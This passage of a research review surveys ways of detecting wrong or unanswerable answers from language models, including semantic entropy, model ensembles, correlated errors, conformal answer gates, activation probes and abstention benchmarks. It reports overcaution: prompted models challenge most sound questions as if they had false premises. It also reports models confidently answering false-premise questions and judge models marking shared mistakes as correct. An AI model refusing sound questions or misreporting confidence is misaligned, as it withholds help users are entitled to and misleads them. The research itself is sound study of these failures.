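They also tested whether disagreement shows where in a text a model is wrong. A stronger model's predictions stood in for the true probabilities. At the largest size tested in each of four public families, the spread explained between 27% and 54% of the variation in reducible loss from one point in the text to another. The entropy of a single model's prediction explained between 10% and 27%. (In much smaller models that the researchers trained themselves, entropy did better.)

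Abe and colleagues found that disagreement between image classifiers adds almost nothing once one knows how unsure the members are. Together, the two results suggest that disagreement is more useful in large language models than in the image classifiers. They aren't directly comparable, though, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared spread and entropy as separate predictors and did not test what spread adds to entropy.

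On ordinary web text, most ensembles predicted worse than one larger model with the same total number of parameters or the same training compute, though the gap generally narrowed as models grew. On the specialised texts, many ensembles predicted better than the single model. Estimates of the size at which a pair would outperform the single larger model on web text are very uncertain. For the Pythia family, they range from about 3 trillion to 1,600 trillion parameters per model.

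### What shared training costs

Developers can save computation by training one model part of the way, copying it, and then training the copies on the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with their own small models, which had at most 170 million parameters. The copies lost much of the disagreement that separate training would have produced:

share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

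Here b/T is the fraction of training the copies share. Copying the model halfway through training loses about 63% of the spread, and copying it with a tenth of training left loses about 82%.

The spread between LoRA adapters attached 62.5% of the way through training was only a quarter to a half of that between full copies made at the same point. Higher-rank adapters predicted better, but even with a rank of half the model's width, they had less than half of the full copies' spread. Developers normally attach adapters to a finished model, so in practice the ensemble members share even more of their training.

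In one experiment, rewarding disagreement during training made the spread between members' predictions 2.3 to 2.7 times as large. But the members' own predictions got worse by almost as much, so the pooled prediction improved little or not at all.

All these experiments measure how well models predict the next token of existing text, not how often an ensemble's members give different answers to a nonsense question. If every member gives the same answer based on the same false premise, comparing their answers won't reveal the error.

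### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

Self-consistency, the most popular substitute for an ensemble, samples several answers to a question from one model, returns the most common answer, and can use that answer's share of the samples as a confidence score. Counting answers is simple for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer.

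Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published a widely used method for this. It has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers at a temperature of 1. Sample one more at a temperature of 0.1 and treat it as the model's answer.
2. Group the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other. A language model makes this judgement, comparing each new answer with the first answer in every existing group.
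3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to one. If the model doesn't reveal its probabilities, use each group's share of the ten samples.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c), where P(c) is the probability of group c.

For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may sometimes give the right protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the similar KRAS G12D. Suppose six of ten samples give the first, three give the second and one names an unrelated protein. The semantic entropy is then

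−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.30 bits

The entropy is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing, even if the wording differs, and reaches its maximum of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits if all ten differ in meaning. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of false answers, divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.39 in the example.

Grouping takes more work when the answers differ. Ten matching answers need nine comparisons, each made in both directions, for a total of 18 judgements, while ten different answers need 45 comparisons and up to 90 judgements.

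Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that are now several generations old. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. The grouping sometimes caused false alarms. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted these as different meanings and flagged the answer.

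### Errors that survive resampling

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed can change them. They state that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. They also left out a set of unanswerable questions written to induce mistakes, because they say these don't lead to confabulations in practice, so their results are weak evidence about how the method handles such questions.

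Any method that samples from one model can only reveal the spread of answers the model already has, because the same weights compute the same probabilities every time. If a model gives one country a probability of 0.97 as the place where an invented treaty was signed, ten samples will all name that country about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of the 0.97 but no sign that the answer is wrong.

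*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers that models gave with a confidence of at least 0.95. Self-consistency separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. Over 68% of one class of confident errors persisted through ten resamplings. The entropy of the next-token probabilities, which needs no extra samples, did better, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732.

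*BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy on its benchmark, well below Farquhar and colleagues' average. A detector that combined semantic entropy with 30 other measurements reached 0.825. The two benchmarks use different questions and models, so we can't attribute the drop to newer models alone.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, sampling each question 50 times per run. The table covers GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions.

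| Model | Majority answer right | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more often than GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions but was no more accurate. If a system had released every answer with at least 80% agreement, nearly half of the released answers would have been wrong. Ding suggests that training a model to be an assistant may concentrate its probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Reshuffling the options showed that part of the agreement also came from a preference for certain positions.

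These models date from 2025, and newer ones are much more accurate, so the error rates are outdated and the ranking is more informative. Agreement was a worse guide to correctness for the largest model than for the mid-sized one. Step-by-step reasoning made high agreement more trustworthy, mainly because it made the answers more accurate.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a series. There were also almost four times as many of these follow-on claims as first false claims. Once a model has written something false, that statement becomes part of the text it continues from, and its uncertainty quickly returns to normal. A question with a false premise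 may have the same effect, because the false statement is in the text from the start.

### Asking a different model

A separately trained model may not share the first model's mistake. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) samples answers from a small panel of open models of similar size and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. It reports that this disagreement reliably identifies wrong answers that one model repeats confidently.

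*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a cheaper check, in which the second model doesn't write an answer of its own. It reads the first model's answer and computes how probable it finds each token. The score is the perplexity, which is the exponential of the average of −log p over the answer's T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p₂(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})) 

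If the first model wrongly answers "1942" and the second gives that token a probability of 0.02, the perplexity is 1/0.02 = 50, and a gate could abstain. If the second model is as confident in the wrong date as the first, the perplexity is close to 1 and the gate accepts the answer. The value of the check therefore depends on how often different models make the same mistake.

### How often models share a mistake

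In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers of over 350 models to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, the average pair of models chose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both got wrong. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, with 349 models and up to ten options, the average pair agreed on 42% of such questions, compared with 13% for random choices. Almost every pair agreed more often than random choices would.

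Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and designs differed. This may be partly because the few questions such models still get wrong have an especially plausible wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

Other studies also found that models often choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. Instead, all 37 chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did so on each of six others. In a smaller exploratory test, Ding found that GPT-4.1 models and two of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

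Releasing an answer only when two models agree is less effective if the models share errors. Suppose each model is right on 80% of questions with four options. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. When both were wrong, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time, or on 1.3% of all questions. The models would therefore agree on 65.3% of questions, and 2% of the released answers would be wrong.

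Now suppose that the models tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong 12% of the time and both are right 72% of the time. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, as on the Helm leaderboard. They then agree on a wrong answer for 7.2% of all questions, and the error rate among released answers is 7.2/79.2, or 9%. That is less than half of a single model's 20% error rate, but the gate removes far fewer errors than it would if the models failed independently.

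Shared errors also make models less reliable at grading each other's answers. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because the judges marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company.

### Voting and abstaining

Shared errors harm voting more than they harm abstaining. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time but made independent errors, a majority of them would be right about 98% of the time.

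At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Voting can't take advantage of this because it can't identify the right model when most are wrong. But a gate that released only unanimous answers would release a wrong one on at most 1.6% of the questions, those where all 15 models were wrong. It would need 15 answers per question and would abstain whenever any model disagreed, even the weakest.

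That protection depends on at least one model having learned the right answer. For a question about an invented treaty, any country a model names is wrong, so the models can disagree only if one declines to answer, rejects the premise or happens to name a different country.

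## Does combining the two methods stop answers to unanswerable questions?

The obvious way to combine the two methods is to compute the score from the ensemble and set the threshold with conformal prediction. If three models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to the answer "Vienna", the pooled probability is their mean, 0.7, and the nonconformity score is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The rest of the procedure is the same as for a single model.

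The coverage guarantee still holds if the developer settles on the models and how to pool them before using the calibration questions. But the combined gate doesn't catch errors that all the models share. If all three confidently name the same country as the place where the invented treaty was signed, the gate releases the answer.

### Pooling scores or voting over sets

A developer could instead calibrate each model separately and combine the prediction sets by majority vote, keeping every answer that appears in more than half of them. This is useful if the developer can see only the sets and not the scores behind them, but the guarantee is weaker. If each set has coverage of at least 1 − α, the combined set's coverage is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − 2α. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) proves this briefly by counting the sets that miss the correct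 answer.

Suppose each of K sets misses the right answer on at most a fraction α of questions. Then, on average, at most αK sets miss it per question. The vote excludes the right answer only when at least K/2 sets miss it, so this can happen on at most a fraction αK / (K/2) = 2α of questions.

With three sets and α = 0.1, the vote fails only when at least two sets miss, so it fails on at most 0.3/2 = 15% of questions. It reaches that limit if each of the three possible pairs of models misses together on a different 5% of questions. Every model belongs to two pairs and so misses on 10%, but the vote fails on all 15%. If the models erred independently, the vote would fail on only 2.8% of questions, and if their sets were identical, on 10%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* treats the 1 − 2α result as basic reassurance that voting can't reduce coverage dramatically.

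Averaging the scores before calibration keeps the full 1 − α coverage guarantee. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used this method to select the relevant sentences of a document, which is a different task from deciding whether to give an answer. It averaged several scores for each sentence, all from one language model given different examples in its prompt each time. On seven tasks, this removed more irrelevant text than hand-written prompts did at the same coverage, and in the best case it roughly halved the amount of text kept.

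Their theory shows that averaging helps when the scorers undervalue different sentences, but can't correct a mistake they share. A threshold keeps every relevant sentence only if it is no higher than the lowest score among them. Suppose one scorer gives two relevant sentences 0.9 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.8. The averages are 0.65 and 0.55, so the lowest score rises to 0.55, which is higher than either scorer's lowest. If the second scorer had given 0.8 and 0.4 instead, both scorers would have undervalued the same sentence, and the lowest average would be only 0.35.

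### A panel of three models

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods in a system that used Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B. The models answered multiple-choice questions and stated a probability for every option. They then received summaries of one another's reasoning and answered again, for four rounds in all. The researchers averaged the models' probabilities and used split conformal prediction to produce a set of options. If the set contained exactly one option, the system released it as the answer. Otherwise, it passed the question to a person.

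After debate, all three models chose the same wrong answer on 23.9% of the questions on which they had first disagreed. The final round had 586 unanimous wrong answers in total. With α = 0.05, the gate blocked 81.9% of them because their prediction sets did not contain exactly one option. It would have released the other 106 or so.

A set can contain several options even if the models agree on the answer. Suppose all three models rank option B first, with an average probability of 0.70, and option C has an average of 0.15. If the threshold is 0.10, the set contains both. The warning then comes from the probability assigned to C, which a simple vote would have ignored.

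Wang, Xie and colleagues report that simple thresholds on the top probability or on entropy caught about as many of these errors as conformal prediction did. Conformal prediction adds the coverage guarantee and a list of candidate answers for the person who takes over. But the guarantee applies only to a round that the developer chooses in advance, not to a system that stops at the first round with a single-answer set.

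### Using the vote share as a score

In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 chains of reasoning from one model for each question. Their score is the winning answer's share of the votes, with more weight given to chains that a separate scorer rates highly. They set the threshold for this score with conformal risk control, which limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer.

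The gain depended on the difficulty of the questions. On school mathematics problems (GSM8K), a model with 1.5 billion parameters was right 82.3% of the time with majority voting and 87.4% with weighted voting. With a 10% limit on wrong answers, the gate answered 95% of the questions and was right on 90.1% of those. On hard competition problems, Qwen3-8B was right 53% of the time without a gate. With the gate and the same limit, it answered 55% of the questions and was right on 83% of those. A gate based on the plain vote share was right slightly more often (84%) but answered only 50% of the questions, so most of the improvement came from abstaining rather than the weights.

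Gu and colleagues also work out exactly when abstaining helps. Let p be the accuracy without a gate, R the share of right answers that the gate releases, and W the share of wrong answers that it releases. Then

accuracy among answers = pR / (pR + (1 − p)W)

Suppose 70% of answers are right (p = 0.7), and the gate passes 90% of the right answers (R = 0.9) and 30% of the wrong ones (W = 0.3). Accuracy then rises from 70% to 87.5%. If R and W are equal, it stays at 70% however many questions the gate withholds, and if W is larger than R, it falls. Answers to unanswerable questions count as wrong. If they get as large a share of the votes as right answers do, no threshold on the vote share can separate the two.

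### When all the votes agree

The vote share can't separate correct unanimous answers from wrong ones, because they all have a share of 1. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often unanimous answers to medical exam questions are wrong. Their system draws eight answers from a model and, if the answers differ, looks up medical texts and tries again. With Qwen3-8B, all eight first answers agreed on 59% of the questions in MedQA. Of these 746 unanimous answers, 100 were wrong. On a much harder set of questions, only 29% got a unanimous answer, but 79% of those answers were wrong.

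A threshold on the vote share must release either all the unanimous answers or none of them, so Wang, Wang and Yang looked for evidence outside the vote. They had the model write search queries for evidence against its own answer, put the retrieved documents in the prompt, and asked the question eight more times. Depending on the collection, the majority answer changed in 14% to 26.5% of cases where it had been wrong and in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it had been right. On MedQA, telling the model to argue the other side without giving it documents changed no majority answers.

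The researchers combined this test with a measure of whether the eight explanations support one another. The combination had an AUROC of 0.685 for separating right from wrong unanimous answers on MedQA. With the error rate among released answers limited to 15%, the gate released 55% of the unanimous answers, and 9.0% of those were wrong. Without the extra test the error rate would have been 13.4%, so withholding nearly half the answers cut it by about a third. The gate could not meet a 10% limit until the researchers added more calibration questions, and it then released 22%.

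Every question in these three studies had a right answer, so the studies did not test unanswerable questions. Searching for evidence might well reveal that a treaty named in a question was invented, since no document would mention it, but nobody has shown this with the medical system.

### Adding a score for correctness

Semantic entropy has the same problem as the vote share. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of Qwen3 4B's answers to trivia questions had an entropy of almost exactly zero. These answers included both right and wrong ones, which no entropy threshold could separate.

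Whether semantic entropy or a probe performed better depended on the model. The probe predicts from the model's activations whether its answer will be right. On trivia, the probe had an AUROC of 0.888 against 0.844 for semantic entropy with Qwen3 4B, but 0.813 against 0.884 with Llama 3.2 3B. The two scores were only moderately correlated, and the probe gave different values to answers that all had zero semantic entropy.

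Phillips and colleagues then combined the scores with logistic regression. Averaged over four models, the combination usually did better than entropy alone on trivia and on two sets of medical questions, with the largest difference when the limit on errors was strict. On biomedical questions, entropy-based gates for Ministral 8B could not bring the error rate among answers down to 15% while letting the model answer a useful share of questions. Gates that included the probe came much closer to their targets. On the hardest medical set, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help the gate meet its target.

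The probe needs labelled examples, from which it learns to predict which answers to ordinary questions are wrong. All the questions in these tests had reference answers. A gate for unanswerable questions may need a different kind of score.

### Whether the question has an answer

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, argues that a gate must avoid two mistakes, giving a wrong answer to an answerable question and answering an unanswerable one, and that one confidence score can't detect both. Wagner tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The first test used answerable and unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset, 150 of each for most models.

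Wagner calculated two scores for every question. The confidence score was based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The answerability score came from a logistic probe applied to the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The table shows the average scores for Gemma 2 2B, in standard deviations from the calibration average.

| Questions | Confidence | Answerability score |
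|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence was high for right answers and about equally low for wrong answers and unanswerable questions. The answerability score was low only for unanswerable questions and hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The other four models showed a similar pattern. Across all five models, trained classifiers that used only confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but they separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. The probe on activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99.

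The probe groups wrongly answered questions with correctly answered ones even when it isn't trained to. Wagner trained a version without any wrongly answered questions, and it still separated them from the unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98.

However, most of the near-perfect result probably comes from differences in wording between the answerable and unanswerable questions. SelfAware takes the two kinds of question from different sources, and a classifier given only the set of words in each question reached 0.87. Asking the model whether it could answer correctly, a prompted version of P(IK), also worked well for some models. It reached 0.88 with Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.59 to 0.66 with the Qwen models.

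### False premises in real questions

CREPE is a harder test because all its questions come from one Reddit forum, where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions rest on a false assumption. Wagner used 500 questions with a false assumption and 500 without. The table shows the AUROC for telling the two groups apart.

| Score | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
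|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Asking whether the premise is false | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Words in the question | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Activations, logistic probe | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Activations, difference between averages | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Confidence barely helped to identify questions with a false premise. The models answered them about as fluently as sound questions, and a larger model did little better than a small one. The activations contained some information that neither the confidence nor the wording did, but the AUROC was only 0.78, compared with 0.99 on SelfAware. Probes trained on SelfAware reached 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, so at least part of what they had learned was not specific to SelfAware.

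Confidence worked much better on questions about obviously made-up things. Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B ordinary factual questions about real countries and about countries with made-up names, and confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90. An unfamiliar name seems to make the model's probabilities less certain. Because a false assumption about familiar things does not have this effect, a gate based on confidence is most likely to fail on the unanswerable questions that people are most likely to ask by accident.

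### A gate with two thresholds

Wagner's proposed gate answers a question only if the answerability score and the confidence both reach their thresholds. It is allowed to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and to release at most 50% of the model's wrong answers to answerable questions. The first limit is a share of unanswerable questions alone, so a gate can't meet it just because such questions are rare, as it could with the earlier limits on wrong answers.

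To check whether a gate met its targets, Wagner chose the thresholds on one part of the data and calculated exact binomial upper limits on another. A gate passed if both upper limits were within their targets, with 90% confidence for the two together. Wagner used a third part to measure how many of the model's right answers the gate released. For comparison, the table includes gates that use only one of the scores and a gate that combines both into a single score by logistic regression.

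| Model | Right answers in the test | Confidence only | Answerability only | Two thresholds | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8 | 12% | 50% (failed) | 62% (failed) | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8 | 38% (failed) | 12% (failed) | 75% (failed) | 75% (failed) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 27% | 55% | 100% (failed) | 73% (failed) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 31% | 44% | 75% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17 | 41% (failed) | 35% | 47% | 47% (failed) |

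The two-threshold gate did best with Llama 3.1 8B, where it released 75% of the right answers, compared with 31% for the gate that used confidence alone. Neither gate released an answer to any of the 41 unanswerable questions used to check the limits, but the confidence gate managed this only because its threshold was so high that it also withheld most right answers.

These percentages come from very few questions. The 75% is 12 answers out of 16, and the 31% is 5 out of 16. Wagner repeated the procedure with 100 random divisions of the data, and the two-threshold gate for Llama passed in 68 of them. On average it released 59% of the right answers, so the division that gave 75% was a fairly lucky one.

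The fused score released 13 of the 16 right answers and also met both limits. Wagner prefers two thresholds because they keep the two risks separate, but acknowledges that fusing the scores is better where the only goal is to answer as many questions as possible within the limits. With Qwen2.5-14B the fused score failed. (Wagner's text calls the two-threshold gate the only one that passed with this model, but the detailed results show that answerability alone passed too.)

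The limit on wrong answers is also very loose, since it allows half of them through. With limits of 30% or 20%, the two-threshold gate did not pass with any of the five models. The models were right on only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions, and each check used only 18 to 23 wrong answers. Even if a gate releases none of 18 wrong answers, the exact upper confidence limit on the share it releases is 15%.

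Blocking questions with real false premises meant withholding more of the sound questions. Wagner calibrated a gate on CREPE using only the answerability score, again with a 15% limit on answers to false-premise questions. The gate passed with four of the five models. In the test, it released 7% to 9% of the false-premise questions with those four, but only 9% to 25% of the sound ones.

Wagner computes each confidence score from a single answer, so the study also doesn't show whether an ensemble or semantic entropy would have detected the false premises.

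### Repeated answers to false premises

Pandey and colleagues' audit of Apple's on-device model provides some evidence on repeated sampling. They drew several answers to each question and abstained when the answers disagreed. This reduced the share of false-premise questions that got a confident made-up answer from 75% to 3%, and accuracy among released answers rose from 43% to 83%.

This result is much better than the example of the invented treaty would suggest, so Apple's model must have made up different details in different samples instead of repeating one answer.

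Comparing five samples worked better than any of the methods tested that needed less computation. On ordinary trivia questions, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, while stated confidence, hedging words and answer length all scored close to 0.5, which is chance. Pandey and colleagues also trained a classifier on 15 features that a user could see in a single answer, such as its length and readability. It reached only 0.55, so a careful reader would have had almost no way to spot the errors from the answer alone.

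The result may not hold for larger models. Apple's model has only about 3 billion parameters, and a stronger model may make up the same detail every time. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 often repeated its wrong answers. The rule also makes the system abstain on some questions it could have answered. A developer could adjust how often the system abstains by calibrating the required level of agreement on a set of false-premise questions.

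### Asking the model to challenge the premise

Telling the user what is wrong with the question would be more helpful than saying "I don't know". Wagner tested this with 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE. The standard prompt only asked for an answer, while a second prompt also told the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering.

With the standard prompt, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly challenged none of the false premises. With the added instruction, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of the sound questions, in one case by denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions. The instruction made the models object more often but barely helped them distinguish false premises from sound questions. Similarly, GPT-3 rejected some sensible questions when it was told to expect nonsense.

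Wagner then used the probe to decide which questions should get the instruction. The table shows the share of questions that the models challenged. In the last two rows, the same share of questions, about 35%, got the instruction.

| When the model gets the instruction | Llama, false premises | Llama, sound questions | Qwen, false premises | Qwen, sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
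| On random questions | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| When the probe gives a low answerability score | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The probe made the challenges much more selective but missed more than half of the false premises. How useful this is depends on how common false premises are. About a quarter of the questions in CREPE contain one. At that rate, 30% of Llama's challenges would be justified if it always got the instruction, and still only 50% if the probe chose which questions came with it.

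A model can also be right to challenge a question but give a false correction. For the runs in which every question got the instruction, Wagner had a program compare the models' challenges with CREPE's corrections. It confirmed a correct challenge for 47% of the false-premise questions with Llama and 61% with Qwen. The program may have missed some good corrections that were worded differently, but other challenges replaced the user's mistake with a new one.

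### Recognising a question without refusing it

Models answer unanswerable questions even though their activations may contain a sign that no answer exists. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied this in 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, using questions that were impossible by the rules of mathematics or programming. For example, a model answered 0 when asked for cot(−540°), which is undefined.

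They compared activations on possible and impossible questions before the model had written anything, and found a single direction that separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.939. They then looked for the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, because developers deliberately train this kind of abstention. If models used the same mechanism for impossible questions, the two directions should be nearly the same. But the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged only 0.087.

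Du and Hu conclude that the models internally represent the impossibility, but that this information doesn't reach the mechanism that produces refusals. In a further experiment on some of the models, they added the impossibility direction to the activations while the model was writing. In the best cases, this changed whether the model treated the question as invalid 33 to 52 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. The signal can therefore affect the answer, though it often doesn't in normal use.

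The cosine was already low in models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so that training didn't create the gap, and it doesn't seem to have closed it either. But models can abstain in ways other than refusing harmful requests. The impossibility direction was closer to a direction that separated replies noting the problem from replies ignoring it, with an average cosine of about 0.40. Language models also did much of the labelling in the experiments that changed the activations, and the researchers did not check every label by hand.

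The findings apply to questions that break a formal rule. Du and Hu treat questions with false premises as a separate kind, and their main claims do not cover them. Wagner's results on CREPE suggest that the signal for false premises is considerably weaker, so those models had less information to use.

The gap matters less for an answer gate than for the model's own replies, because a gate can read the activations directly and abstain even if the model would have answered. However, the companies behind most commercial models do not give outside developers access to the activations. Those developers have to rely on sampling, other models, or objections in the model's own replies.

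### How often models object without a gate

Language models vary widely in their willingness to abstain from answering. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures this willingness using 20 datasets, which include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. It reports that models given further training to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects of much of that training. A carefully written system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) increased abstention but did not solve the problem. Newer models may behave differently.

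BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev, has 100 nonsense questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. They use real technical terms and look legitimate, which makes them some of the harder nonsense questions to recognise. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting and reports that they clearly objected to between 2% and 91% of the questions. The table shows a selection of the results.

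| Model | Clear objections to nonsense |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, several agents | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% |

Newer models have replaced most of these, so the ranking is out of date, but it still shows that the failure is not inevitable. Claude models took the first 11 places, although Claude Opus 4.1 had scored only 43%. Size explained only some of the differences, since DeepSeek V3.2 is larger than Qwen 3.5 but did much worse. Arena infers that developers can train models to detect nonsense.

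More reasoning did not reliably help, and for several model families it made the results worse. Arena suggests that training a model to solve problems may lead it to spend the extra effort on constructing an answer instead of examining the question. This is consistent with the drop in abstention on AbstentionBench. Someone building a gate therefore can't rely on a model's skill at hard problems to predict how often it will reject a bad question.

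The scoring leaves some room for doubt. Three language models grade each reply as a clear objection, a partial one or none, and they agree about 80% of the time. One of the graders, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also the top-ranked model. In *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on a little-known blog, Ashita Orbis argues that the test measures a style of reply as well as the ability to detect nonsense, because it rewards models that flatly decline to engage. A model that identifies the problem but still tries to help gets only the middle grade.

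The test also consists entirely of nonsense questions, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. Llama and Qwen nearly did so under Wagner's instruction, challenging most of the sound questions as well as the false premises. A developer who wants to replace the gate with a model that objects on its own would also have to measure how often it objects to sensible questions, including the unusual ones that Davis used to catch out GPT-3.
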